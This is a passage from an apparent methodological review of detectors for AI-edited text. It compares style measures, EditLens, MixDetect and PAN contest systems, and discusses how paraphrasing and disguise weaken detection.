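| Grammar | 1 | 0.03 | −0.30 | 0.03 |
| Tone | 6 | −0.27 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Structure | 2 | −0.38 | 0.49 | −0.06 |
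| Fluency | 4 | −0.41 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| Paraphrasing | 3 | −0.42 | 0.62 | −0.10 |
| Clarity | 4 | −0.47 | 0.66 | −0.17 |
| Concision | 5 | −0.70 | 0.80 | −0.61 |

Apart from grammar correction, the edits that shortened texts most tended to raise diversity most and lower entropy most. Shortening a text has both effects by itself, because diversity is measured here by the plain type-token ratio. GPT-OSS 120B, the one editor that kept the length about the same, raised entropy (d = 0.44), as generation does. Much of the contrast between editing and generation may therefore be due to length. Shan and colleagues checked for an effect of length in generated text but do not report doing so for edited text.

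Length can't explain why diversity rose in edited scientific abstracts (d = 0.39), because editing made them longer, which should have lowered it. Entropy rose too (d = 0.69), so the edited abstracts did show the joint increase typical of generated text. Miletić and Falk also found higher entropy in revised scientific passages.

The overall figures are uncertain. Averaging the table's rows, weighted by the number of prompts, gives about 0.5 for diversity and almost zero for entropy. Different spreads within the categories could explain part of the gap between these averages and the overall figures, but the reported fall in entropy does not look robust.

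The paper's figures for lexical density, the share of content words, contradict each other. The main text reports a huge fall (d = −3.10) and calls it the dominant effect of editing. A value that large would mean nearly every edited text had a lower share of content words than its source. But in the appendix, lexical density rises in seven of the eight categories, by 0.17 to 0.45, and hardly changes in the eighth. It also rises in four of the five kinds of text. Groups that mostly rose can't average out to a large fall, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. Until someone recomputes them, lexical density can't be used as evidence for or against editing.

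### A neural detector built for edits

EditLens, the detector that Thai and colleagues built, estimates how much AI has changed a text. To train it, they had three models edit human texts and measured the distance between learned representations of each original and its edited version. They then fine-tuned a language model to predict that distance from the edited version alone, so a user doesn't need the original draft. EditLens's score runs from 0 for human text to 1 for fully generated text.

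To check whether the distances matched human judgment, the researchers asked three people which of two edits showed more AI editing. With the distance counted as a fourth judge, agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best version of EditLens, with 24 billion parameters, sorted texts into human, edited and generated with a macro F1 of 0.904. This fell to 0.866 on emails, which were not in its training data, and to 0.850 on text from an unfamiliar model. Three of the four researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes a commercial detector.

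Shan and colleagues compared their 14 style measures with two smaller versions of EditLens, one based on RoBERTa and the other on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They also averaged the scores of different detectors. The table shows AUC.

| Detector | Human or generated | Edited or generated | Human or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style measures | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| EditLens, RoBERTa version | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
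| EditLens, Llama version | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Average of style and EditLens (Llama) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Style measures did better at telling edited from generated text, and EditLens did better at telling human from edited text. Shan and colleagues conclude that the two are complementary and that combining them helps on both tasks, but on the second task the combination (0.94) did worse than the Llama version of EditLens alone (0.97). The gap was wider at a threshold that flags 5% of human texts, where EditLens caught 91% of the edited texts, the combination 71%, and style measures alone 34%.

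A plain average weights the weaker detector as heavily as the stronger one. A classifier that learned to weight the two scores could have given style very little weight on this task. Averaging is therefore a poor way to test whether style adds anything to EditLens, and the result doesn't prove that it adds nothing. On the other task, the combination improved on style measures alone by only 0.01.

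### Is it really style that separates edited from generated text?

The comparison favours the style classifier because Shan and colleagues trained it on their own corpus, with the same editors and kinds of text as in the test, but used EditLens as published. The next table uses the Llama version of EditLens and shows how often each detector classified edited texts correctly.

| Edit ratio | Style, edited or generated | EditLens, edited or generated | Style, human or edited | EditLens, human or edited |
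|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 92.7% | 99.8% | 68.0% | 46.8% |
| 20–40% | 91.7% | 92.6% | 80.5% | 88.0% |
| 40–60% | 93.0% | 70.7% | 87.0% | 96.1% |
| 60–80% | 93.6% | 46.2% | 89.2% | 98.9% |
| Over 80% | 91.8% | 40.5% | 81.3% | 97.5% |

EditLens tends to confuse heavily edited text with generated text, as expected of a score for the amount of AI involvement. The style classifier's accuracy on the same task barely depends on the edit ratio. This is odd if the classifier relies on the remaining human style, because a text with 70% of its words changed should then be harder to tell from generated text than one with 10% changed.

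Text length could explain this result, since two of the 14 measures are word and sentence counts. Many of the human texts were whole web pages, so an edited page may stay much longer than a generated one no matter how many of its words change. Repeating the test on texts cut to the same length would show how much of the 0.98 comes from style.

The style classifier also seems better at catching the lightest edits (68% against 47%), but it does this by flagging far more human writing. Its accuracy on a balanced test set was 72.5%. If it caught about 87% of the edited texts there, as it did in the larger collection, it must have wrongly flagged about 42% of the human ones.

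Shan and colleagues also applied a classifier trained only on human and generated text to the edited texts. It labelled 8.5% of the most lightly edited ones as AI, and 32.4% of those with an edit ratio of 60% to 80%. Such a classifier might suit a teacher who allows AI editing, but it would miss most cases for a teacher who forbids it.

Given three classes (human, edited and generated), the style classifier labelled 32% of edited texts as human and only 6% as generated. It also labelled 19% of human texts as edited, so an "edited" label from these measures is weak evidence that a writer used AI.

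### What about word counts?

Shan and colleagues did not test a classifier based on words or n-grams, although editing seems to clearly change how often some words appear. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in the edited texts as in the human ones, and "consequently" was 21 times as frequent. "Hence" was about a sixth as frequent. EditLens takes the text as input and can use such differences, and a TF-IDF classifier could also learn them, but the 14 style measures can't capture them.

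The gap between 0.80 and 0.97 on human and edited text may therefore be partly because one detector doesn't use words and the others do. It is not yet known whether style measures would improve a word-based detector of editing. If they did, they would be most useful on light edits, since a proofread text may contain no telltale words such as "notably". But light edits also change the style measures little. In the grammar category, the type-token ratio was the only vocabulary measure that changed noticeably, and it moved in the opposite direction from how it moves in generated text. One possible reason is that correcting a misspelling removes a "word" that occurs nowhere else in the text.

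### Where in the text did the editing happen?

A document-level measure can also miss editing that is concentrated in one place. Suppose a model rewrites a tenth of the sentences in an essay and lengthens them from 15 words to 25. The essay's average sentence length rises only from 15 words to 16, which is well within the normal variation between essays.

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, address this with a neural detector that judges each word separately. It estimates whether AI editing affected the word and, if so, how large the change was. For the whole text, they define the amount of editing as

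S = Q × M,

where Q is the share of words affected and M is the average size of the change to those words. Light changes to half the words (0.5 × 0.2) and complete replacement of a tenth of them (0.1 × 1) both give 0.1, but the two texts would look quite different to a reader.

Bao and colleagues' detector identified edited words with an AUC of 0.885 and sorted whole texts into human, edited and generated with a macro F1 of 0.916. Its overall scores ranked texts much as EditLens does, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.94. Bao and colleagues trained it on the EditLens data, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. As prompts asked for heavier polishing, the share of words the detector marked as affected rose steadily, while the average size of each change stayed fairly stable.

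Finer distinctions are harder to make. A second task in the 2025 PAN contest asked teams to sort texts into six kinds, including human drafts that a model had polished, human openings that a model had continued, and machine drafts that a person had edited. Bevendorff and colleagues report that the best system, a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters, reached a macro F1 of 0.65. Their RoBERTa baseline scored 0.61 on the development texts but only 0.48 on the test texts, many of which came from unfamiliar sources and models.

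*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) proposes a detector that uses the logical structure of the argument as evidence of who created the text, and the style of small units, roughly clauses, as evidence of who edited it. This approach suits AI-edited text well because a model can reword every sentence and still leave the writer's argument in its original order. The detector outperformed 12 other methods on a four-class task.

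### Paraphrasing and deliberate disguise

Disguise differs from ordinary editing in that someone changes a machine text to get it past a detector. In the 2025 contest, it considerably weakened Ochab and colleagues' system, which used grammatical and word frequencies. The AUC was 0.958 on plain texts and 0.884 on a set of mostly disguised ones. Accuracy, with partial credit for undecided cases, fell much further, from 0.882 to 0.625. The system could still rank many of the texts correctly, but its threshold no longer suited them. The second set also covered different topics, so disguise may not account for the whole drop.

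Detectors missed many more machine texts when their style was disguised, but they still recognised most disguised human texts as human. The people who wrote the human texts were trying to hide their own habits, not imitate a machine, so the result doesn't show that human writers in general are safe from false flags.

Paraphrasing machine text with another model was the most effective disguise in the contest. Even the winning system missed 42% of the paraphrased texts, although no other disguise affected it. Bevendorff and colleagues caution that the paraphrasing software often produced garbled text, which a reader would notice.

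TF-IDF has worked better on disguised text than its simplicity would suggest. In the easier 2024 contest, a team using only the top 1,000 TF-IDF features came third of 30. It scored 0.886, against the winner's 0.924, in Bevendorff and colleagues' evaluation on 70 variants of the test data. Przystalski and colleagues attribute the result mainly to robustness against disguise. The method may be robust because it draws evidence from a thousand common words and phrases, so a disguise that changes some of them leaves many intact.

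The frequencies used by Ochab and colleagues may be similarly robust in easier conditions. They report that in earlier work on texts of one kind, their approach withstood a single round of paraphrasing. But their system has no document-level measures, so its results don't show how well lexical diversity or variation in sentence length would work on paraphrased text. Paraphrasing that replaces words but keeps sentence boundaries should damage n-grams more than sentence measures, while splitting and merging sentences could damage sentence measures more.
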